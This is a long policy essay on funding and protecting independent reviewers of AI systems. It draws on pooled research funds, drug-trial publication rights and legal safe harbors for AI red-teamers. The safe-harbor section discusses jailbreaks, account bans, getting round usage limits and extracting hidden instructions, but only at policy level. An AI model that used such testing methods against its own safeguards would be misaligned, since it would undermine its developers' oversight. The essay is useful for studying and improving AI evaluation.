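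The institute held a competition to choose the analysts, and Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave them access to the data. The team, led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, tested more than 30 other possible explanations for the deaths, from altitude to health services. It got essentially the same results as the original researchers. Vehicle makers had helped to fund the institute, and they continued to do so after its work supported stricter limits on pollution.

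The Council for Tobacco Research also promised independence, and a board of outside scientists reviewed its grant applications. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, most of the large US cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for research into smoking and health. The pool they set up later became the council. Many respected researchers took the money, but much of their work dealt with the basic biology of disease and did little to settle whether cigarettes caused it. Industry lawyers also selected "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board and supported scientists who could help the companies in court or before Congress. The companies agreed to dissolve the council in a 1998 settlement with US states, and in 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had used it in a decades-long fraud.

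Having respected scientists on its board doesn't make a pooled fund independent. The scientists on the tobacco fund's board could reject a weak application, but they couldn't stop the companies from funding other projects through their lawyers. An AI fund should pay for reviews through only one route and publish a list of everything it pays for.

The two pools also had different kinds of contributors. The cigarette companies all benefited from doubt about the harms of smoking. The EPA and the vehicle makers often wanted opposite answers, so a biased result that pleased one would anger the other. The Health Effects Institute notes that the EPA, industry and Congress had all called for the reanalysis. The Institute takes no policy positions, which makes it easier for both sides to keep paying, whereas the tobacco council publicly defended the industry's claim that the case against smoking was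 unproven.

The institute's approach can be slow. GAO's 1986 review, *Air Quality Standards*, found that the institute had completed only 4 of its 49 projects six years after it was founded. That pace may suit research on air pollution, but an AI developer may want to release a model within weeks.

### A levy that companies can't refuse

Contributors to both research pools could stop paying, but US public companies can't withdraw from the levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to pay a share based mainly on their market value. Under the board's rules, an auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's payment is overdue. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

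This protects the board from any single company, but not from politicians, as its retreat over firm rotation showed. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the final law left that provision out.

The levy pays for inspections of audit firms, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors. AI companies could start with a similar levy that funded only back-checks. Funding back-checks would cost far less than paying for every review. The tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that they can make auditors more accurate even when the client hires the auditor.

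### How much a few cases can prove

Case histories are good evidence that something is possible. In the Six Cities reanalysis, independent analysts worked on confidential data, reached a result that some of their funders disliked, and published it. Internal documents can also reveal how control worked. Lawsuits against tobacco companies forced the release of records showing who approved the special projects, which no comparison of published studies could have revealed.

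But these histories can't show how much each feature matters. The Health Effects Institute and the tobacco council differed in their contributors, governance, leadership and subject, and nobody can test the effect of changing just one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that government money alone kept the institute honest.

The choice of cases can also mislead, because people remember the tobacco council for its scandal and the institute for lasting. A pool whose contributors quietly steered it might still look like a success if it never faced a lawsuit.

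### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the reviewers, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

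The plan would also require reviewers to have good security and a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses. The fund would rotate reviewers after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring in its founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The plan can be compared with the earlier pools and the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues proposed in 2026.

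| Pool | Who pays | Who governs | Who picks the people doing the work | Can a contributor leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Government and vehicle makers, about equally | Independent board | The institute, with expert committees | Yes |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies | The companies | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, lawyers for special projects | Yes |
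| US audit regulator | Mainly public companies, by law | Members appointed by the SEC | The regulator | No |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | AI companies, possibly with donors | Independent nonprofit | The fund | Yes, unless they sign a binding commitment |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Developers, by law | Administrator separate from developers and reviewers | A committee with fixed terms | No |

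The plan would choose reviewers much better than the tobacco council did, but its funding has the same weakness because all the main contributors want their models to look safe. Donors could balance them only by giving much more than they have so far. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, that fund totals a little over $10 million, including the companies' money. An equal contribution from governments would bring the plan closer to the Health Effects Institute.

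The AI Safety Fund also shows that a pool can easily lose its independent manager. Koivula and Tlaie cite its original arrangement, in which the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the fund directly since then. There is no sign that the companies wanted this change, but a new fund's charter should name a backup administrator and bar the contributors' association from taking over.

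When the AI Safety Fund opened, it paid only for research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. An expanded fund with the same terms would still exclude unreleased models and internal research plans, which are the main subjects of confidential safety critique.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that builds its own data centres would pay far more than one that rents the same computing power, because rent is usually an operating cost. Companies could dispute how much of a shared data centre counts as general-purpose AI. A levy based on total spending on computing for AI, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

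Sanctions against companies that retaliate may be the hardest part to make work. A voluntary fund can expel a company, but expulsion saves the company money and ends the reviews. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies with credible reviews, so that an expelled company would lose the discount, but they acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure.

Kalkar and colleagues avoid this problem by making contributions a legal duty. But lawmakers would have to pass the law, and the Franken proposal shows how a law can fail if it leaves the decision to a regulator. A law for AI should therefore itself create the levy and the board, with a start date that applies unless lawmakers vote to change it. Until then, a voluntary fund could ask companies to deposit several years' contributions in escrow. A company that disliked its review could refuse to cooperate with the next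 one, but it couldn't take back the money.

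## Publication rights in medical research contracts

Pooling or escrowing the fee can protect a reviewer's income, but the contract may still let the developer keep the report from the public. Drug companies and university doctors have argued over publication rights for decades, and medicine has the best evidence on how publication terms work in practice. Before a clinical trial can begin, an ethics committee has to approve its protocol, the document that sets out the plan. The committee keeps a copy, which often states who may publish the results. Researchers can later compare it with the journal article to see how much control the company kept and whether the article mentioned it.

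### What the protocols gave sponsors

A 2006 study by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, also published in Danish as *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined 44 published trials that companies had initiated and that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of them, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 protocols had other constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript first. In 16 trials the company could see results as they came in, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

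Gøtzsche and colleagues reported that none of the articles mentioned these facts, although Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*, counted one that disclosed the company's access to early results. Gøtzsche's team had turned to Denmark because they couldn't get trial protocols in the UK. After they published their findings, a national drug industry body formally accused them of scientific misconduct.

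The study also covered 44 protocols from 2004. According to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study, 61 percent of the protocols gave the company ownership of the data or the right to approve the manuscript, and another 32 percent had other constraints.

A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 86 percent gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. The researchers combined these two rights because the wording was often ambiguous, so the 86 percent isn't a count of vetoes. Among protocols with an agreement, only 3 percent of those for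 company-run trials left the investigators free of constraints, compared with 64 percent of those for investigator-run trials.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, distinguished between kinds of restriction. They used freedom of information requests to get documents for 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013. In 27 trials the company could comment on manuscripts, and in 13 of those the investigators had to comply with the comments. A right to comment can therefore give a company control over the text. In 21 trials the company could also delay publication.

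| Protocols approved | Sample | Any restriction on publication | Stronger restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95, Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 company-initiated trials | 91% | Company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript: 50% |
| 2000–03, Kasenda and colleagues | 456 trials with an agreement in the protocol | 86% | No separate count |
| 2004, Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 company-initiated trials | 93% | Company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript: 61% |
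| 2012–13, Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 trials with industry involvement | 71% (91% of fully company-sponsored trials) | Investigators had to comply with comments: 31% |

In company-run trials, publication restrictions were about as common in 2012 as in 1994. But a restriction in a protocol doesn't show that the company ever used it. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask investigators whether a company had stopped or changed their articles, and they say they can't estimate how often this happened.

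### What readers could find out

Most of the published articles didn't disclose these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found published articles for 240 trials whose protocols gave the company a right to review or disapprove. Of these articles, 177 didn't mention the agreement, 45 reported it, and 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish. Only 25 articles in the whole comparison suggested such freedom, so 18 of those 25 contradicted the trial's protocol.

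A company without a veto can also influence an article through employees who co-author it. Two thirds of the articles had at least one company employee as a co-author, including 14 of the 37 that suggested unrestricted publication rights.

Mello and colleagues (2005), cited by Kasenda and colleagues, surveyed 122 US medical schools, and 107 took part. About 85 percent of those said they wouldn't approve a contract that let a company revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. The schools were less strict about milder forms of control. Only 47 percent would have stopped a company from inserting its own statistical analyses, and half would have let it draft the manuscript. These answers are administrators' descriptions of their policies, and a contract that nobody checks may not follow the policy.

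*Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* reports survey answers from 376 investigators who had signed contracts for company-funded trials. Of these, 56 percent said all of their contracts had restrictive confidentiality clauses, and 19 percent weren't sure.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1988, Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), signed a contract with Flint Laboratories to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing products. She was a natural choice because she had published a letter favouring Synthroid in 1986. *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA (Rennie, 1997), quotes a clause under which her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. Dong signed because she assumed the clause was routine.

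By the end of 1990 the results showed that all four products were equivalent. Dong's team calculated that replacing Synthroid with the others might save $356 million a year. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. A university lawyer had earlier told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but she withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication, after another told her that UCSF wouldn't defend her team if Boots sued.

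Boots had a strong reason to want a delay. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reports that Boots invoked the clause while selling its drug business to BASF for $1.4 billion, a deal that Dong's paper could have harmed. While Dong couldn't publish, company employees published their own analysis of her data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. The company gave way in November 1996, after press coverage and pressure from the US drug regulator, and JAMA published the original paper in April 1997.

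No court ruled on the clause. Uncertainty about who would pay for a lawsuit was enough to stop the paper, even though the company denied threatening to sue. UCSF's rules already banned vetoes, but until 1993 the university had no general requirement for a central office to review such contracts. Rennie, a deputy editor at JAMA, clearly took Dong's side, but he based much of his account on letters and memos from the time.

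### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri's case shows that a researcher can face legal threats even without a confidentiality clause. Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was studying deferiprone, a drug that removes the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. The fullest account is an inquiry report published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT).

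The drug company Apotex sponsored two trials. One contract let Apotex control communication of the data for a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The other, for a longer-running study, had no confidentiality clause. In early 1996 Olivieri saw signs in that study that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this, but the chair of the hospital's ethics board directed her to inform patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else.

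Both contracts let Apotex end the trial at any time, so Olivieri could lose her research even where she was free to speak. An AI reviewer would be in a similar position if the developer could cut off access during a review.

CAUT's inquiry found that neither the hospital nor the university gave Olivieri effective support until early 1999. For much of that time the university was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex, though this doesn't prove that the possible donation caused its inaction. It also found that one of her collaborators, whose research Apotex still funded, reanalysed the trial data and published findings that the drug was effective and safe, without disclosing the funding.

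Apotex maintained that it had a genuine scientific disagreement with Olivieri, and regulators in Europe and the United States later licensed the drug for some patients. CAUT's *Olivieri report deemed one sided anti business*, a critical response to the inquiry, argues that the committee avoided the central ethical problem of how to choose between conflicting interests. The committee held that an investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell the participants, whether or not other experts agree. A similar standard for AI would let a reviewer warn about a serious fault before anyone had proved it.

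A later dispute at UCSF ended better for the researchers. They had tested an experimental AIDS vaccine made by the company Immune Response, with disappointing results, and refused to let the company add its own statistical analyses to their paper. The company demanded that they not publish, withheld some of the data, and in 2000 filed a $7 million legal action after they published anyway. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish. The researchers had a contract they could rely on and a university willing to defend it, but they still had to publish without the withheld data.

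### Journal rules and comment windows

In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals set stricter standards for company-sponsored trials, requiring that authors have access to the data and control the decision to publish. A team at Duke University then asked 108 US medical schools about their contracts. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* reports that at the median school, only 1 percent of agreements guaranteed authors of multicentre trial reports access to all the data. Duke Health puts the figure at 50 percent for schools that coordinated such trials.

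The interviews took place between November 2001 and January 2002, too soon for the new standards to have changed many contracts. The Danish protocols from 2012 and 2013 are better evidence of the long-run effect, and they still contained many restrictions. Disclosure may have improved somewhat. The Danish articles from the 1990s trials didn't mention the limits on publication, while about a quarter of the articles that Kasenda and colleagues found mentioned an agreement. Editors can reject an article whose authors lacked control, but this puts no pressure on a company that doesn't want the article published.

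A comment window gives the company a fixed time to respond to a paper but no power to block it. UCSF's rules let a sponsor comment for 30 days and allowed up to 60 more if it wanted to file a patent. With that limit in her contract, Dong could have submitted her paper in 1991. Boots raised scores of objections over four years, so a window should run only once, and the investigators should be free to reject any comment. If the company doesn't reply in time, the investigators should be able to publish.

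Companies have some good reasons to ask for a delay in publication. Kasenda and colleagues accept a temporary limit while a patent application is pending, but they reject patents as a reason to withhold results permanently. They also note that separate articles on parts of a multicentre trial could confuse readers.

There is little direct evidence on how well windows work. The protocol studies didn't compare publication rates under windows and vetoes, and Kasenda and colleagues put both in one category. Rennie cites a survey of 2,100 life scientists, almost 20 percent of whom had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those 410 scientists, 28 percent, or about 5 percent of everyone surveyed, said one purpose was to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The survey couldn't show whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

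### Registration and compulsory reporting

Registering a trial means listing it and what it will measure in a public database before it starts. Psychiatric News (2005) describes an agreement between journals and drug companies to register all but the earliest-stage trials, so that readers could compare the published report with the original design. Registration also lets outsiders notice when a trial produces no report.

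Many investigators were slow to adopt trial registration. In the investigator survey, 39 percent said they had registered all their trials since 2005, 32 percent said only some, and 20 percent weren't sure.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register trials in advance. Registration makes it harder to search through many outcomes and report only the favorable one, which could explain the drop. But ordinary medical care also improved over the same period, which left new treatments less room to help. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these two explanations.

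Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post results in the public registry, generally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41 percent had met the deadline and 64 percent had reported results, on time or late. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government hadn't imposed any at the time of the study.

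The European Union had a similar rule, and Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that about half of the 7,274 trials due to report results had done so. Companies had posted results for 68 percent of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for only 11 percent. New UK regulations, scheduled to take effect in April 2026, make registration and a public summary of results legal requirements. It is too early for compliance figures.

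Compulsory reporting therefore seems to need someone who checks compliance and is willing to punish violations. It's also easier to enforce than a broad promise of openness, since anyone can check whether the results are in the registry.

### A right to publish and a duty to publish

A right to publish lets researchers release their results, while a duty requires them to. In the European figures, the freedom to publish did not ensure that results reached the registry. Universities and hospitals running their own trials usually had no company that could stop them from publishing, yet they posted results far less often than companies did. Some of these institutions may have published in journals instead, and companies have staff whose job is to file such reports.

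The protocol data are consistent with this. Kasenda and colleagues found no publication for 11 of the 39 trials (28 percent) whose protocols left investigators free of constraints, compared with 39 percent of trials where the company had a right to review or disapprove. With so few unconstrained trials, this difference could easily be due to chance. Company-run and investigator-run trials each led to a published article 60 percent of the time.

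A right to publish also leaves the decision to the person who could suffer for being candid, so it does little for someone who needs the next contract. Even professional bodies can feel this pressure. Rennie reports that during the Dong dispute, the American Thyroid Association narrowly voted down a proposal to ask Knoll to allow publication. Knoll, BASF's drug subsidiary, owned Synthroid by then and provided more than 60 percent of the association's commercial sponsorship. Researchers may find company money harder to refuse when other funding is short. *Principles for Strengthening the Integrity of Clinical Research* warns that flat US government budgets made commercial funding more attractive.

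Optional publication can also mislead readers even when every report is accurate. Suppose reviewers carry out 20 confidential safety reviews in a year, and five find a serious fault. The reviewers publish all 15 favourable reports but only two of the critical ones. Readers then see 17 reports, 12 percent of them critical, although 25 percent of the reviews found a serious fault.

A duty to publish would correct this, and it could also protect the reviewer. A developer may see a critical report as hostile if publication was optional. It has less reason to blame the reviewer if the contract required publication, though it could still resent the findings. The duty should also bind the developer, as the US law binds trial sponsors, because the developer usually holds the records and, unlike the reviewer, doesn't risk losing a client by publishing.

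A strict publication duty is easier to impose in medicine because a company generally can't sell a new drug without running trials. The same duty might discourage AI developers from agreeing to reviews, which are voluntary.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Trial results rarely carry security risks. A paper showing that a cheap thyroid drug works as well as an expensive one may hurt a company's profits, but it doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. An AI safety review may contain details that would help an attacker, and those details might still be dangerous after 90 days. Some redactions may therefore have to last for years, which is longer than filing a patent ever justifies.

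A comment window needs one more step in AI than in medicine. If the developer and the reviewer still disagree about a passage when the window closes, an independent person with the necessary security clearance could decide whether it stays in. The reviewer could publish the overall conclusion in the meantime, so a dispute over one paragraph wouldn't delay the whole report.

Registration should carry over more easily. An entry could name the reviewer, the system and the questions under review without revealing how the system works. If the system is still secret, a third party could hold the entry and publish it when the developer releases the system. Reviewers often find new questions as they work, so the register should allow dated changes.

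The most serious findings may have to be reported privately before they can be published. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of the hormone drug tibolone in breast cancer patients, which ended early after the drug proved to increase the risk of the cancer returning. According to a German television programme, the manufacturer informed regulators, ethics committees, study centres and participants, but the full results came out only a year and a half later. The delay kept other doctors from examining the data, although the participants had already been warned. An AI reviewer who finds a fault too dangerous to publish could have a similar duty to tell a government body at once, and the public register could record the date of that warning without its contents.

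## Legal safe harbors for outside testers

A publication right helps a reviewer who has a contract with the developer. Many other researchers test AI models after release without asking permission. They have signed no confidentiality agreement, but they usually need an account with the developer, and the account's terms may forbid their tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue these testers or close their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper has 23 authors and was released in March with an open letter that other researchers could sign.

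### Terms that forbid testing

The proposal compares the policies of seven companies. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited common test methods such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The terms generally let the company close a user's account without giving a reason, or even sue the user. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

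Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered research on traditional security problems, such as ways to break into other people's accounts. A tester who got a chatbot to produce hate speech was not protected. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so the company with the most to lose from a tester's findings could decide whether to protect that tester.

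Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check whether those suspensions were unfair. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the proposal's authors. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him while he was showing that its image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Another tester, Boucher, says on his website that a service banned him for similar work.

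*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* reports that researchers said they sometimes chose milder tests to stay out of trouble, for example by testing text instead of more shocking images. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk about the proposal, Longpre said researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. Neither of the promises he and his colleagues wanted would help with that worry.

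These accounts come from informal conversations among people who already do this kind of research. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely. The accounts therefore show that some researchers changed their plans, but not how many did or how much important work they abandoned.

### Two promises to testers

The legal safe harbor deals mainly with two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Under the proposal, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorized, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research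 was done in good faith.

A company can't waive criminal law, though. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even as a test. The paper therefore calls on governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, pass safe harbors of their own.

The technical safe harbor protects testers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith testers, and wouldn't use possible harm to its interests as a reason to restrict research. It would also offer an appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

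To see why testers need both promises, suppose a researcher sees a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 and a 30 percent chance of losing accounts worth $40,000 to the rest of the lab's work. The expected loss is $5,000 from the lawsuit and $12,000 from the accounts. A legal safe harbor alone would remove only the first loss, leaving about 70 percent of the total.

In return, the tester would have to:

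- test only the systems that the company's policy covers
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- leave other people's data alone, and if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it and delete any copies

The secrecy period works like a comment window in medical research, except that the company uses the time to fix the flaw.

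### Deciding who counts as a researcher

A company that promises not to suspend researchers' accounts has to distinguish researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve testers. Each of these organizations would receive its own access codes, so the company could trace misuse to the organization responsible. Meta used a similar arrangement when the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

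The authors admit that this could fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their harshest critics. A lottery for reviewers has the same weakness when the developer controls the list of candidates. The authors propose that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools, help choose the partners.

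A company that doesn't want to share this decision could make it alone and let an independent person hear appeals. Researchers would register their names, affiliations, topics and dates in advance. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether its owner belonged to a recognized institution and had followed the disclosure rules, and whether the prompts fit the registered topic. An appeal might take up to 30 days.

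Registration should work well for a university lab, but less well for someone like Southen, because an independent artist may have no recognized institution to vouch for him. The company also learns from the registration forms which weaknesses a critic is looking for, which could be a reason to have an outside body hold the forms.

### The risk of misuse

Companies write these terms to deter people who want to use a model for fraud, malware or other serious harm, and an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection, even if they called themselves a researcher. They add that account bans can discourage honest testers from studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

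That is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can wait until the facts are known. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company suspends an account to stop harm while it is happening, and an attacker posing as a researcher may get dangerous instructions before anyone reviews the case. The paper accepts that the technical promise is harder to keep and may need advance review. It also says that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse deserves more empirical study, and that companies will worry about their trade secrets.

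A reasonable compromise might be for AI companies to promise not to take legal action against any tester who follows the rules, but to protect accounts from suspension during the most dangerous tests only if they approved the tester in advance. Someone studying political bias poses much less risk than someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon.

### Protections in computer security

The proposal borrows heavily from computer security, where companies and governments have spent years working out how to treat uninvited testers. Many organizations now publish vulnerability disclosure policies that explain what outsiders may test and where to report their findings. GitHub, for example, promises not to take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. It also won't give a researcher's name to third parties without written permission. IBM (2025) also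 has a safe harbor for good-faith research on security flaws.

Copyright law also exempts some security research. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, allowed security testing of copy-protected music CDs in 2006 and of video games in 2010, then granted a broader exemption in 2015 for good-faith security research on a wide range of devices. The exemption now covers a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or a system whose owner or operator has given permission. It therefore protects someone taking apart their own router, but is little help to someone testing a chatbot on a company's servers without the company's consent.

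In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This is a policy for federal prosecutors, and the department could withdraw it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

Much AI safety testing falls outside all three protections, because a biased or dangerous answer isn't necessarily a security flaw. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) says that Congress encourages companies to protect security research, but not yet AI safety research.

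### What companies changed

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal, before it was public, by extending its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors welcomed this but found the scope ambiguous. Eight of them note in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Cohere also allowed adversarial testing if testers reported what they found, though it made no explicit legal promise.

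*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged such evaluation.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, addresses what happens after a tester finds a problem. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass each report to every company it may affect, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In terms of the formula for adversarial strength, the safe harbors mainly help people find and report faults, and this system would help the reports reach someone who can act.

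The European Union adopted part of the idea in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results under certain conditions. But the code is voluntary, and evaluators apply for access under criteria the developer sets, so this isn't a general promise to uninvited testers.

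HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched standard terms for AI research on 20 January 2026. Organizations that adopt them agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them (HackerOne, 2026). The terms apply only to AI systems that the organization owns or controls.

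HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, corrects the weakness that Longpre and colleagues had found at Meta and Anthropic. It says that an organization shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should look to common best practice if the two sides disagree. It also says that protection can't be withdrawn retroactively. But it doesn't provide an independent judge for these disputes or an appeals process for suspended accounts.

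New programmes get HackerOne's older security safe harbor by default but have to opt in to the one for AI. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in the launch announcement but didn't say whether Anthropic or any other developer of leading models had adopted the new terms.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also tried to change the law while they were asking companies for promises. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 so that people could study bias in AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and several researchers who wrote the 2024 proposal asked for a wider version covering other harmful outputs. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024) reports that opponents, including film and app industry groups, feared piracy and more cyberattacks.

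Petitioners had to show that the law was more likely than not to interfere with lawful research over the next three years. In October 2024 the head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing their request, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian had adopted her recommendations in full.

The Register of Copyrights called outside testers' research valuable and probably non-infringing. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which sets out her reasons, concludes that Section 1201 wasn't the obstacle, because companies controlled access to their own systems and could close accounts regardless of copyright law. In support, the Office quoted a warning from the 2024 safe harbor proposal that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

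The Office also doubted that common test methods broke the law. A banned researcher who opens a new account still signs in with a valid password. Someone who spaces out requests to stay under a usage limit is, if anything, complying with it. A jailbreak prompt goes through the system like any other prompt, even if it produces an answer the company wanted to block.

The petitioners also had little evidence. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and academic researchers cited the open letter's many signatories as a sign of a likely chilling effect. But the Office had seen no specific project that anyone had dropped because of Section 1201. In one study, researchers limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, but they didn't mention a fear of legal action. Southen opened two more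 accounts after his bans and finished his project.

The Office also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that research outside its terms was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, agreed with most of this legal analysis but supported an exemption. It argued that a jailbreak could break the law if it revealed a model's hidden instructions, and it gave more weight to academics' statements that Section 1201 had deterred them.

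Supporters of the petition found some good news in the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers threatened under Section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning in their defence. One of its two authors had argued for the exemption at the Office's hearing. The article also acknowledges that researchers still have no formal exemption, that other methods such as breaking encryption may still be illegal, and that companies may still have claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

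The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions and set 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. After the 2024 decision, a petition would have a better chance if it named actual projects that researchers abandoned because of Section 1201. Such cases may be hard to find if account bans deter researchers more than the law does.

### Does protection lead to more reports?

Surveys suggest that legal threats worry security researchers. In a survey published in 2016 by a working group that NTIA convened, 60 percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92 percent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the company agree on when to publish. Some researchers who fear legal action evidently still report flaws, and the 60 percent figure doesn't show how often that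 fear stops them.

Research on social media is a closer comparison because the company also controls the platform. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 article in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X (formerly Twitter) for fear of a lawsuit. But X also ended free access to much of its data that year, which would have stopped some projects anyway. People who have lost a project may also be more likely to answer such a survey.

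The evidence that safe harbors increase reporting is weaker still. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies that included a promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. The same order required them to open a channel for reports, so the legal promise might have had little to do with any later rise in reports. Many researchers may only have needed an address to write to. Companies that voluntarily adopt a safe harbor raise a similar problem, because they may also offer bigger rewards or answer reports faster.

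HackerOne could run a better test because its AI safe harbor is optional. It could take a group of interested customers, randomly choose half to adopt the terms immediately, and have the rest wait six months. Researchers could then compare the number of confirmed, serious flaws in each group. Counting all reports would be misleading, because a safe harbor might also attract careless ones.

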